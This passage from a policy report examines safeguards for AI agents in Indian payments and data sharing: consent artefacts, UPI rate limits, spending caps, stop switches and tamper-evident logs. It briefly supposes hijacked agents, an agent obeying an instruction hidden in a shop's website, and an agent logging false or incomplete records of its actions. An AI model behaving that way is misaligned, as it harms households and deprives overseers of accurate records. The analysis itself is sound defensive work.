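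People who were willing mainly cited convenience and trust in the lender. Neither reason requires a customer to read the terms, and CGAP's published results don't show whether customers could say afterwards what they had approved. About a fifth of those who shared bank statements for a loan said the lender required it. They may have understood the terms, but they could refuse only by giving up the loan.

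In a study for the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, Jain examined more directly whether the consent is meaningful. Jain compared the framework with six principles drawn from feminist work on sexual consent, using the rules, the aggregators' early apps and policies, and interviews with 11 people between November 2020 and January 2021. Jain found the framework notably better than earlier ways of obtaining consent, but also found many weaknesses. Jain attributes many of these to treating aggregators as a "silver bullet" while leaving the conditions around them unchanged. The interviews preceded the public launch, and many interviewees were building the system, so the study is better evidence about the design than about customers' experience.

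In December 2025, Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, made a blunter objection. He said that customers give a single consent for everything and that "nobody understands the fine print", according to Outlook Business' *SBI MD Flags Concerns on Account Aggregator's Single Consent Mechanism*. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the rules, since Sahamati requires a separate artefact for each purpose and says that one consent can't cover both a loan and a budgeting service. The second is more serious, and requiring separate consents doesn't answer it if customers don't read them. Tewari's bank has an interest in the matter, because aggregators let rival lenders see records that once gave a customer's own bank an advantage.

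Sahamati's case for the framework rests mostly on lending. IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026) reports Sahamati's estimate that aggregators helped lenders make 36.8 million loans worth Rs 3.82 trillion in the financial year to March 2026, or 8.4 per cent of retail and small-business lending by value. At participating lenders, 18.2 per cent of these loans went to people who had never borrowed from a formal lender, and 19.8 per cent to women.

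This is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because without the same percentages for loans made in other ways, one can't tell whether the data helped first-time borrowers or whether these lenders would have served them anyway. For the half-year to September 2025, Sahamati collected figures from 16 lenders and scaled them up to the whole network. It also asked lenders for their opinions, and 17 of 19 reported at least a moderate improvement in their ability to judge borrowers, while eight of nine expected loans made with aggregator data to perform better. The report doesn't compare default rates or interest rates, and Sahamati receives part of the network's fees. Some borrowers plausibly got loans they would otherwise have missed, but nobody has yet measured how many.

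### When the agent approves

Now suppose the household tells its agent to find the cheapest loan for the refrigerator and lets it use the aggregator's app. Ten lenders ask for bank records, and the agent approves all ten requests within a minute, without anyone in the household reading them. Each consent artefact has the right recipient, period and expiry, so it passes the bank's checks and the bank sends the data.

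The bank cannot tell whether a person or software approved the request. It checks the aggregator's signature, which proves only that the aggregator recorded an approval. The Reserve Bank of India's directions require aggregators to identify their customers, but none of the required fields records whether the approval came from a person or from software. The Reserve Bank has the power to add such a field, but it would help only when the agent identified itself.

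The law requires more than a valid file. Roy explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of India's DPDPA* that under the data protection act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action. Telling an agent to find a loan is an affirmative action, but it is harder to call it specific or informed consent to ten transfers of bank records when the household didn't know which lenders would ask or for what.

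But if Tewari is right, nobody was reading the requests before agents arrived either. An agent can at least read every field every time. It could notice that one lender asks for 14 months of records when the others ask for six, and drop that lender. A household with an agent like this might be better protected than one that taps "approve" to get to the next screen.

How well an agent decides on consent requests depends on what it knows and whom it serves. Bank records can reveal payments to a fertility clinic or a trade union, and the agent may not know that the household would rather pay slightly more interest than let ten lenders see them. If the agent's maker earns commission from lenders, the maker has a reason to have it approve requests freely. Current guidance doesn't help much because it concerns human readers. Sahamati's *Consent Guidelines*, for example, recommend plain language,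 a choice of Indian languages and visual cues such as bank logos.

The checks that don't depend on anyone reading the consent request still work. Even a careless agent can't approve more than one fetch or more than 14 months of records for a loan application. The directions also allow only firms supervised by a financial regulator to receive data on a customer's behalf, so the agent can't approve a transfer to an unlicensed lender. But customers may fetch their own records through an aggregator, and an agent acting as the customer could presumably do the same. The records might then end up on the servers of the agent's maker, with no artefact naming the maker as a recipient.

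The gap will matter more as aggregators become interoperable. The Reserve Bank announced in October 2026 that customers would be able to reach all their linked financial data through any one aggregator, according to The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026). The start was planned for the end of December, but Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) reported that it had been moved up to December 1. Interoperability makes it easier for a customer with accounts at several banks to reach their data, and does the same for an agent that has the customer's login.

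### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to require a person to approve each request. For payments this would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but consents to share data are much rarer. The network handled a little over 700,000 a day in mid-2026, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). With 80 to 90 million users, that is about one consent per person every four months. Approving each one with a fingerprint, which an agent can't supply, would take the household very little effort. The case for this remedy weakens if agents start to approach ten lenders where a person would have approached two, because people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them.

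A household could also set its rules in advance and leave the aggregator to apply them. Roy notes that an expert committee whose report helped to shape the act imagined consent managers running a "dashboard", where users would choose their preferences for different types of data from a menu. The household might allow its agent to approve single fetches of up to six months of records for loan applications, and require it to ask about anything else. Because the aggregator would check each approval against these rules, they would still hold if someone hijacked the agent. The household would also have read the rules, since they would be short and it would have chosen them itself. But rules about data types and periods can't cover every objection a household might have, such as not wanting a particular lender to know about the clinic.

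When agents deal with each other, the terms of consent also keep changing. A lender's agent might first ask for six months of transactions, then ask for monthly monitoring a week later. With versioned consent, each change would produce a new numbered version that both agents would sign, and every data request would have to cite the current number. The bank would refuse a request under an old version. The Account Aggregator framework already does something similar when a customer revokes part of a consent and the aggregator sends the bank a new consent artefact.

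Versioned consents would let people establish later which terms applied to a given transfer, although people disagree about how far such records can settle who is liable for an agent's mistake. Software could also compare the old terms with the new, so an agent could narrow a consent on its own but would need the household's approval to widen it. But if nobody understood the first version, an exact list of later changes doesn't tell the household what it has agreed to.

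Notices could help customers catch some of the mistakes that get through. The Reserve Bank of India's directions already require each artefact to contain an address that receives a notice whenever someone uses the artefact to obtain data. If that address belongs only to the agent, the customer won't see the notices. With a copy sent to their phone, the customer could at least revoke a monitoring consent before the second fetch, though the lender would already have the first set of records.

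Some critics would rely less on consent. Jain cites the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who has suggested relying on the accountability of those who use the data instead. This argument is stronger when agents approve requests. A lender must delete the refrigerator applicant's records after 15 days whether a person, an agent or nobody read the request, and improving the approval step doesn't make the lender more likely to do so. Jain thinks consent is worth rescuing. The two positions are compatible, because a customer can decide who gets the data and an auditor can check what happens to it afterwards.

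Sahamati's limits apply to each consent separately, not to the total number of consents, so an agent could send the household's bank records to a hundred lenders in an afternoon without exceeding any limit.

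## Limits on how often and how much an agent can transact

A rate limit restricts the number of requests or transactions in a period, which keeps faulty software from repeating a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A daily ceiling on consents, for example, would stop an agent from sending a household's bank records to a hundred lenders in an afternoon. A value cap limits how much money an account can lose. A cooling-off delay holds a request for a set time before it takes effect, so that someone can cancel it. An emergency halt blocks further activity by an account, an agent or a whole market until somebody lifts it. It keeps losses from growing but can't recover money that has already gone.

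All of these catch honest activity too, and much of the argument about them is over how much inconvenience to accept.

### Counting requests

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window. Suppose an app may check a customer's balance 50 times a day and the count returns to zero at midnight. An agent could make 50 checks at 11:59 p.m. and another 50 at 12:01 a.m. without exceeding the limit on either day. Likewise, if the grocery agent's Rs 2,000 allowance renews at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend Rs 4,000 in the minutes around the reset.

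A common alternative is the token bucket, which holds at most *b* tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate *r* until it is full. Each request uses one token, and a request made when the bucket is empty fails or has to wait. In any period of length *t*, at most *b + rt* requests can pass, because the bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more. This limit holds whenever the period begins, so an agent can't exceed it by timing requests around a reset.

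A token bucket limits bursts only if its capacity is small. With a capacity of 5 and a refill rate of 45 a day, at most 50 requests can pass in any 24 hours, and no more than 5 in the two minutes around midnight. An agent with a good reason to make 20 requests in a row, though, can make only 5 and must then wait 32 minutes for each of the rest. An operator could avoid this delay by raising the capacity to 50 and the rate to 50 a day, but then 100 requests could pass in 24 hours, as with the fixed window.

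A token can also stand for a rupee, so that the bucket limits how much the agent spends. But a bucket that never lets more than Rs 2,000 through in seven days has to refill by less than Rs 2,000 a week, so the agent couldn't spend the household's full budget every week. A rolling window fits this household better, because the bank adds up what the agent has spent in the past seven days before each payment and refuses any that would take the total over Rs 2,000. The bank has to look up each recent payment, but it keeps those records anyway.

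### How status checks overloaded UPI

In April 2025, banks' software flooded India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) with requests. No AI agents were involved, but the episode is probably the best available test of rate limits on a national payment system.

Banks and apps use UPI through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed types of request that one program can send another. One API makes a payment, and others check a balance or whether a payment went through. NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API’s* (2020) restricted them to processing customers' transactions, managing risk and fraud, and other purposes that NPCI specified. It also repeated an earlier rule that only the customer, using the UPI app, may start a balance check. Read literally, that rule would stop the grocery agent from checking the balance before it buys rice. But the circular set no numerical limit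 and described no technical block, saying only that NPCI could take "suitable action" against a member that broke the rules.

A bank that sends a payment and gets no confirmation can use the "check transaction" API to ask NPCI whether it went through. On 12 April 2025, some banks sent these checks repeatedly without waiting for answers, and a few also checked old payments, according to Kapronasia's *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring*, which summarises NPCI's analysis. The checks congested NPCI's servers. Such congestion can get worse as slower servers leave more payments unconfirmed, which prompts banks to send more checks.

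*UPI outage caused due to certain banks, says NPCI* (Gupta, 2025) reported that fewer than half of payments succeeded at the worst point of the outage. The disruption lasted almost five hours and was the fourth in 18 days. NPCI then asked the bank mainly responsible to stop using the API temporarily, according to BOOM's *UPI Faced a Crash This Weekend*. This was a narrow emergency halt, since it applied to one function at one bank, and it seems to have depended on the bank's cooperation.

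Accounts differ on whether the banks had broken a numerical limit, though any limit that existed evidently had little effect. Outlook Money's *NPCI Tightens UPI API Rules From August 1 After Repeated Outages* says the protocol already allowed only three checks per payment, 90 seconds apart. But a participant quoted in Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) suggested three per payment as if it would be a new rule, and said that existing limits "are not enforced since the ecosystem works with trusted partners".

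NPCI issued firmer rules within weeks. IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* describes a notice from late April that set the waiting time and the maximum number of status checks. A circular of 21 May covered ten APIs and took effect on 1 August. The table gives the circular's main limits, based on the summary in Khanduri's *NPCI Guidelines On UPI And API Usage* (2025).

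| Request | Limit |
|---|---|
| Status of a payment | Three checks within two hours, with a wait of at least 90 seconds before each |
| Account balance | 50 checks per user, per app, per day |
| Accounts linked to a customer | 25 requests per customer, per app, per day |
| Recurring payments under a mandate (AutoPay) | Outside peak hours only, with one attempt and up to three retries |
| List of verified merchants | Once a day, outside peak hours |

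Peak hours run from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 5 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. During these hours, banks must also restrict requests that no customer started and must queue automated ones, according to BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines*. If NPCI treated the grocery agent's purchases as AutoPay, payment for an order placed at 6 p.m. would have to wait until after 9:30 p.m.

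NPCI also reduced banks' need to send queries. Banks must now show the customer's balance with every successful payment. If NPCI's online system still has no record of a payment after two hours, the bank must look for it in the settlement files or make a single query through the dispute system.

### Who applies the limits

NPCI set these limits but left most of the counting to the banks and apps. The April notice told banks to monitor and moderate the requests they send. It also required them to have their use of the APIs reviewed immediately, and then every year, by an auditor approved by CERT-In, India's computer security agency. By 31 August 2025, payment providers had to sign an undertaking that their requests were rate-limited and queued. A provider that failed to comply risked penalties, restricted access to the APIs or a freeze on signing up new users.

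Kawale (2025), in *NPCI Steps Ups UPI Vigil to Prevent Disruptions*, reported in May that NPCI might also impose rate limits on the APIs itself, and Kapronasia described such limits as under consideration. In June, NPCI was still briefing members on compliance, including "right usage of APIs", according to its *Abridged Minutes of UPI and Services Steering Committee Meeting* (2025).

UPI's caps therefore depend heavily on promises and annual audits, even though they look like infrastructure-level oversight. Each bank is supposed to enforce the waiting time on its own software, and if that software ignores it, an auditor may not arrive for months. If NPCI counted requests at its own servers, it could refuse the fourth status check whatever had gone wrong at the bank.

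It still makes sense for banks to count requests too, because NPCI uses some capacity even to refuse a request, while a limit at the bank stops the request from reaching NPCI at all. Participants should apply the limits first, and NPCI should enforce them again as a backstop. This is even more important for agents, because there will be more agent makers than UPI banks, and NPCI will know most of them less well.

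### Outages since the caps

NPCI's own published record shows one incident of unscheduled downtime in March 2025 (95 minutes), two in April (120 and 180 minutes), and none from May to August. Four months without downtime would have been likely even without new rules, because NPCI had recorded unscheduled downtime in only one of the 62 months from January 2020 to February 2025 (January 2022). The August caps had also been in force for only the last of those four months.

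The record also leaves out some failures that customers would notice. NPCI reports 99.72 per cent uptime for April 2025, which matches the 120-minute incident alone. The 180 minutes in which about a fifth of payments failed don't seem to count. The record shows no downtime for August 2025, although UPI had an outage that month. NPCI attributed it to faults at partner banks, as the title of StartupTalky's *NPCI Blames Partner Bank Glitches for UPI Outage Affecting Millions* indicates.

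Disruptions continued in 2026. Lokmat Times' *UPI Down* (2026) describes failures across Google Pay, PhonePe and Paytm one evening in February, and IANS's *UPI outage* reports a disruption on 1 April that mainly affected the State Bank of India. Neither report attributes either disruption to status checks. Both rely on only hundreds of complaints to the website Downdetector, so they give little idea of the scale.

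UPI payments grew from about 172 billion in 2024 to more than 228 billion in 2025, according to National Herald's *UPI ends 2025 at record highs*. A flood of status checks hasn't visibly brought UPI down again under this heavier load, which is encouraging. The caps probably helped, since they address the cause that NPCI identified, though they wouldn't have prevented a fault inside a bank. NPCI may also have added capacity, and banks that had just caused a national outage had reason to fix their software anyway.

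### A cap for each agent and the total loss

Suppose an attacker hijacks 100,000 copies of the grocery agent at once, perhaps by corrupting a software update. Each copy can spend at most Rs 2,000 a week, so the households could together lose Rs 200 million in the first week. No household loses more than Rs 2,000, and every payment passes the bank's check.

More generally, the loss is at most *N × C × w*, where *N* is the number of hijacked agents, *C* is the weekly cap and *w* is the number of weekly allowances they can use before someone stops them. The individual cap fixes only *C*, while *N* depends on how popular the product is and *w* on how quickly somebody notices. If all the allowances renew at the same moment and the attacker strikes just before then, *w* is 2 and Rs 400 million can be lost within minutes. If the banks checked payments only against a Reserve Pay block of about Rs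 10,000, the agents could lose Rs 1 billion.

The cap is still worth having because it keeps each household's loss small, and most households could survive losing a week's grocery money. But small losses are easier to overlook, because a household missing Rs 640 may assume that somebody ordered more rice.

Requests can also add up to a very large total even when every agent stays within its limit. UPI has more than 400 million users, according to Outlook Money. If each user had an agent that made all 50 balance checks allowed per day in a single app, UPI would receive 20 billion checks a day, about 24 times the number of payments it now carries.

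An operator also needs to cap the group's total spending. Suppose the 100,000 households normally spend Rs 150 million a week through this product, or about Rs 21 million a day. NPCI could suspend the product whenever its daily total passed Rs 40 million, which would limit the first day's loss to that amount. The cap works only for registered agents, and it would also block honest purchases, perhaps on the eve of a festival, when spending doubles for legitimate reasons. An attacker could also deliberately push the total over the limit to disrupt the service.

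Caps can also apply to the accounts that receive money, which makes stolen funds harder to collect. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, a discussion paper published by the Reserve Bank of India in April 2026, includes the option of limiting what an account may receive to Rs 2.5 million a year unless the bank has reviewed the account further. The bank would hold any excess until the customer showed that the money was legitimate. An attacker would then need at least 80 accounts to collect Rs 200 million in a year, which is an obstacle, though organised fraudsters already use networks of other people's accounts. A regulator can also set a cap according to how secure a participant is, as Brazil did when it limited transfers by some institutions until they met new requirements.

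### Delaying larger payments

The Reserve Bank's paper also proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of Rs 10,000 or more from individuals and small firms to other people's accounts. The payer's bank would debit the money provisionally, and the payer could cancel for any reason during the hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could ask the payer to confirm it.

The reason was a steep rise in reported fraud, from 260,000 cases worth Rs 5.5 billion in 2021 to 2.8 million cases worth Rs 229 billion in 2025. According to the Reserve Bank, account takeovers are now a negligible part of this fraud. In most cases a fraudster tricks or frightens customers into making the payment themselves, so the PIN is correct and the bank sees nothing wrong. An hour's delay gives the victim time to calm down or call a relative.

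Payments above Rs 10,000 made up about 45 per cent of reported frauds by number but 98.5 per cent by value. This is a good argument for the threshold, since it exempts small payments but covers nearly all the money in reported frauds. We can't infer from these figures how much a delay would save. Fraudsters could split a payment of Rs 100,000 into eleven smaller ones, each below the threshold, unless the bank also added up the day's transfers. The Reserve Bank pointed out that fraudsters could also talk victims into using the proposed exemption for urgent payments and trusted payees.

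An hour may also be too short for some frauds. In a "digital arrest", a caller poses as the police and intimidates the victim, often staying on a video call for hours. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) puts reported losses from these frauds at more than Rs 6.47 billion across about 21,900 complaints in the first eight months of 2026, or roughly Rs 295,000 per complaint.

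A delay would mostly inconvenience honest customers. Even if all the reported fraud in 2025 had gone through UPI, it would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the money UPI moved that year, so nearly all delayed payments would presumably be genuine. Banks would also have to build systems to queue and cancel payments.

Other countries delay fewer payments. British payment firms may hold a payment for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Banks in Singapore must impose restrictions for at least 12 hours after certain risky events, such as when a customer activates digital banking on a new device. The Reserve Bank's paper describes these rules but doesn't report how much fraud they have prevented.

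In November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the mandatory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), which cites other reports. Customers could instead name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person didn't approve a transfer within an hour, the bank would cancel it. The arrangement would be voluntary and would not cover UPI, payments to merchants or recurring mandates.

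The one-hour delay would have done little about the grocery agent, since its purchases are small and go to shops, which the proposal exempted. A delay gives a frightened person time to reconsider, but a hijacked agent will still confirm the payment an hour later, so the bank would have to ask the household to confirm it instead.

Singapore's approach seems more promising for agents. A delay after someone creates a mandate or raises its cap would give the household time to notice a mandate it hadn't approved. The agent's owner would wait once per mandate instead of once per purchase, so daily shopping could go on as usual.

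### Emergency halts

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far, to stop automated activity quickly. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an American exchange automatically paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. American regulators who investigated the crash took this as evidence that even a very short pause can help when programs are reacting to each other faster than people can follow.

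Longer halts have a more mixed record. India's exchanges pause trading when a main index moves by 10 per cent. They did so for 45 minutes on 13 March 2020, and the market ended the day about 4 per cent up. They paused trading again ten days later, and the market ended that day about 13 per cent down. These two days alone don't show what effect the halts had.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent move. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a halt sell early, which helps cause it. A cap on the total spending of all agents running the same product could have a similar effect if the agents could see how much remained, since each would have a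 reason to buy before the others used it up.

Exchanges also rely on brokers to limit their own orders, much as NPCI relies on banks. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lacked adequate controls to stop orders that exceeded its own capital limits, although a rule already required such controls.

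The November draft proposes a "stop switch" for Indian bank customers. According to Mithun MK in *RBI draft*, it would block all future debits the customer initiates, new mandates, and registration of the account on new UPI apps, but not incoming money. Turning it off would require a check at least as strong as the one used to turn it on. Customers could also set their own caps per transaction, per payee and per day, which would override any higher limit set by the bank or the payment system. The Reserve Bank is taking comments until 14 December 2026 and proposes that the rules start in July 2027.

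Business Standard's editorial adds that, under the draft, a bank would be negligent if it failed to apply a control the customer had chosen. This gives banks a direct financial reason to make the caps work, and a clearer one than a signed undertaking to NPCI does.

The stop switch leaves existing recurring mandates in force, so that a customer who presses it in a panic over a suspicious call doesn't miss an insurance premium. If the grocery agent's authority counts as one of these mandates, a household that sees strange purchases and presses the switch will block its own payments while the agent keeps paying. The household would have to find the mandate and revoke it separately. The Reserve Bank could fix this by extending the switch to any mandate under which software chooses the payee or the amount. Insurance premiums would still be paid, because they don't require software to choose either.

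## Audit logs and what they prove

Even with a spending limit, the household needs an audit log to see what its agent bought, and it matters who keeps the log. An ordinary log is a file or database table that whoever runs the computer can edit. Suppose the grocery agent's maker keeps the only record of the agent's orders, and a faulty update makes the agent buy cooking oil twice. The maker could delete the duplicate order before anyone complained, and the file would look normal.

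A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change but can't prevent it, since the maker could still wipe the disk. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records, and aim only to ensure that outsiders find out.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, that is often 32 bytes long. The same data always give the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

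In a hash chain, the keeper hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on. If *x*ᵢ is the entry at position *i* and *H* is the hash function, then the hash at position *i* is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ). Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so if the keeper alters entry 3, *h*₃ and every later hash change.

The keeper of a hash-chained log could alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so the change is detectable only if someone else already holds one of the originals. The keeper therefore signs the latest hash at regular intervals and gives it to outsiders. Someone who received the 100th hash, *h*₁₀₀, on Monday can check on Friday that the first 100 entries still produce it.

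Hash chains become harder to check as they grow. To check that entry 3 belongs to a chain, an outsider has to recompute every later hash up to one that the log's keeper has signed. Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at up to 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype, which uses a tree of hashes instead, needed 3 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With four entries, the keeper hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, and *c* and *d* to get *f*. Finally, it hashes *e* and *f* together to get a single root, which it signs and publishes.

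To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies that entry, *d* and *e*. The checker hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *f*, combines *e* with *f*, and compares the result with the published root. For a log of four entries, the keeper needs to supply only two hashes. To pass off a false entry, the keeper would have to find different data that produced the same hash at some step.

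Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 800 million entries, roughly the number of payments UPI handles in a day, needs 30 levels, since 2²⁹ is about 537 million and 2³⁰ about 1.07 billion. A proof then takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so a customer's phone could check that a payment was in the day's log without downloading anyone else's payments. In a hash chain of the same length, the proof would take 400 million hashes on average, or 12.8 gigabytes.

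The keeper might also roll the log back to an earlier point and replace the entries after it. Crosby and Wallach's design lets an auditor who holds an old root and a new one demand a short proof that the new log contains everything in the old one. A keeper could still show one log to the household and another to the bank, so the two have to compare the roots they receive. Someone other than the keeper has to do these checks, and Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

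### What a sound log leaves open

A log can pass all of these tests and still be false. If the agent orders ten litres of oil but records five, the hashes will preserve the false figure. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change that entry without being detected.

The hashes also can't show that an entry was never made. If the agent places an order without logging it, every proof still works, and only a comparison with another record, such as a bank statement, will reveal the omission. A rail has an advantage here over an agent's own log. A UPI payment between two banks leaves a record at each of them and at NPCI, and the totals have to agree at settlement. But the agent's searches and its messages to sellers don't pass through UPI, so the payment records can't show whether its log of them is complete.

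A list of an agent's actions does not show why the agent took them. It may have bought rice because of an instruction hidden in a shop's website. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes that agents record their reasons. Before using another company's service, an agent would state how it understood each clause of the terms. Before each action, it would cite the relevant clause and explain in ordinary language why it was or wasn't going ahead.

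Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved acceptance but not understanding. Kadaboina argues that agents could do better because they can read every clause before every action.

An agent's recorded reasons would help an investigator find honest mistakes, such as a misread clause. They are much weaker evidence when an agent misbehaves, because the agent writes them itself. A hijacked agent can give a sensible reason for a purchase that the attacker chose. Kadaboina acknowledges this but still says the records prove compliance, which seems too strong. Two parties could also agree to rewrite their shared records and sign them again. Kadaboina suggests storing hashes of the records in an independent log to expose such changes.

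### Estonia's X-Road and its data tracker

Estonian agencies and companies have exchanged data since 2001 over a system called X-Road. Each organisation connects through its own gateway, known as a Security Server. When a hospital asks the population register for an address, the hospital's server signs the request and the register's server signs the reply. The servers also timestamp and log the messages, which makes it hard for the hospital to deny later that it asked. The signature identifies the hospital, but it doesn't show which doctor wanted the address or why.

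By default, a Security Server keeps whole messages, including any personal data in them. According to X-Road's security documentation, the server stores them unencrypted unless an administrator turns encryption on. An administrator can also choose to log only metadata, such as who sent a message and when, or nothing at all, according to *Message Logging in X-Road 7* from NIIS, the institute that develops the software.

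NIIS's *Statement regarding the research piece by Privacy International* points out that Estonians can't read these logs. They can instead use the data tracker, a separate system that has been on the state's web portal since 2017 and lists who looked at a person's records, when and for what purpose. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* notes that the owner of each database has to build its own connection, so the completeness of the list depends on the owners.

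Soon after the tracker opened, people with no recent appointment found that doctors had apparently been looking at their data. When a family doctor looked up a patient, the software also fetched details of the patient's close relatives, according to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*. Notaries and the unemployment insurance fund also made unlawful queries. Many institutions had used a broad query where a narrow one would have been enough, and they began to correct this once people could see the results.

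The tracker also exposes deliberate snooping, such as a doctor looking up a neighbour. The fine is usually no more than about €100, but Maarja Kirss of Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate thinks knowing that others can see the lookup deters officials more than the fine (Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*). This is plausible, but it is her impression and isn't based on a comparison of snooping before and after the tracker.

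In a more serious case, the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and agencies respect the constitution, found in July 2025 that authorities had used a state register to obtain bank data without a proper legal basis. European Network of Ombudsmen's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025) puts the number of statements at 2,000. One bank, LHV, is claiming €247 million from the Financial Intelligence Unit over 1,289 alleged unlawful accesses in five years, according to Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*. Every request came from an agency authorized to use the register, so checking the requester's identity would not have blocked any of them.

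The government then allowed investigative agencies to use the register only if, from 1 October 2026, account holders could see the queries in the tracker. The tax board and the bailiffs connected to the tracker in time. The police and the Internal Security Service didn't, and on 22 October the justice ministry asked for their access to be closed, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports.

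Only 22 of Estonia's more than 300 state databases are connected to its data tracker, according to Tähismaa (2026) in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*. On 26 November the government approved a bill that would make connection compulsory by the end of 2030, but parliament has yet to pass it. Under the bill, people would be able to see each query of their data for three years, though queries made for a criminal investigation might not appear until it was over. The justice minister says the tracker has already helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

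Even a known request can go unquestioned for a long time. *Estonia’s Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the police, while reviewing a gun licence, asked the state's health data centre for an ambulance record, and the centre supplied it. The police later reviewed their own requests and missed this one. The centre acknowledged only on 3 November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis for supplying the record.

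Logs on shared infrastructure such as Estonia's X-Road also do little against thieves who bypass it. In 2024 hackers exploited a flaw in pharmacy software and stole the personal data of about 750,000 people, more than half of Estonia's population. In August 2026 a company that runs software for dentists told the police that someone had repeatedly broken in and downloaded patients' records (Meditsiiniuudised's *Keskkriminaalpolitsei pidas kinni patsientide andmete ebaseaduslikus allalaadimises kahtlustatava mehe* (2026)). Both thefts were from private companies' own systems, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the data left through X-Road.

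### Audited authorities and public logs

Website certificates allow a direct comparison between outside audits and public logs, because browser makers relied on audits first and added logs after the audits had failed. A browser uses a certificate to check that an encryption key belongs to a particular site, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates. A browser trusts many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so a single careless authority can let an attacker impersonate Google. Browser makers therefore required the authorities to pass regular outside audits.

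DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits when an attacker broke into its systems in June 2011. On 10 July the attacker created a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July but didn't warn the browser makers. The certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys. Investigators found no antivirus software on the servers they examined. Because the attacker had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, the investigators couldn't be sure they had found every false certificate.

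Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which an authority submits each certificate to public logs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates how these logs work as Merkle trees with one certificate per entry. Each log returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically a day. Chrome and Safari reject certificates issued since 2018 that lack these timestamps. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate won't work in those browsers unless the authority publishes it. This largely solves the problem of missing entries.

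The case of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, shows how much a log can add to an audit. On 14 September 2015, Symantec issued an unauthorised test certificate for google.com. Chrome already required logging for certificates of that class, and Google found the certificate within four days. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec's annual audits hadn't uncovered these certificates.

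The most recent of these cases is weaker evidence for the value of logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority also subject to outside audits, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's widely used internet directory service. Fina said they were tests, and nobody has found any misuse. Windows trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

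| Authority | First false certificate | Outsiders noticed | Delay | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 10 July 2011 | Late August 2011 | About 7 weeks | A user saw a browser warning |
| Symantec | 14 September 2015 | By 18 September 2015 | At most 4 days | Google was watching the logs |
| Symantec | 14 July 2016 | 19 January 2017 | About 6 months | An independent researcher searched the logs |
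| Fina | February 2024 | 3 September 2025 | About 18 months | Outsiders found the certificates in the logs |

The longest and shortest detection delays both involved public logs. In 2015, Google was checking the logs for its own name. Cloudflare missed the Fina certificates, which were in the public logs for a year and a half, because its monitoring service failed to raise alerts for numerical addresses. The company had also left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many alerts.

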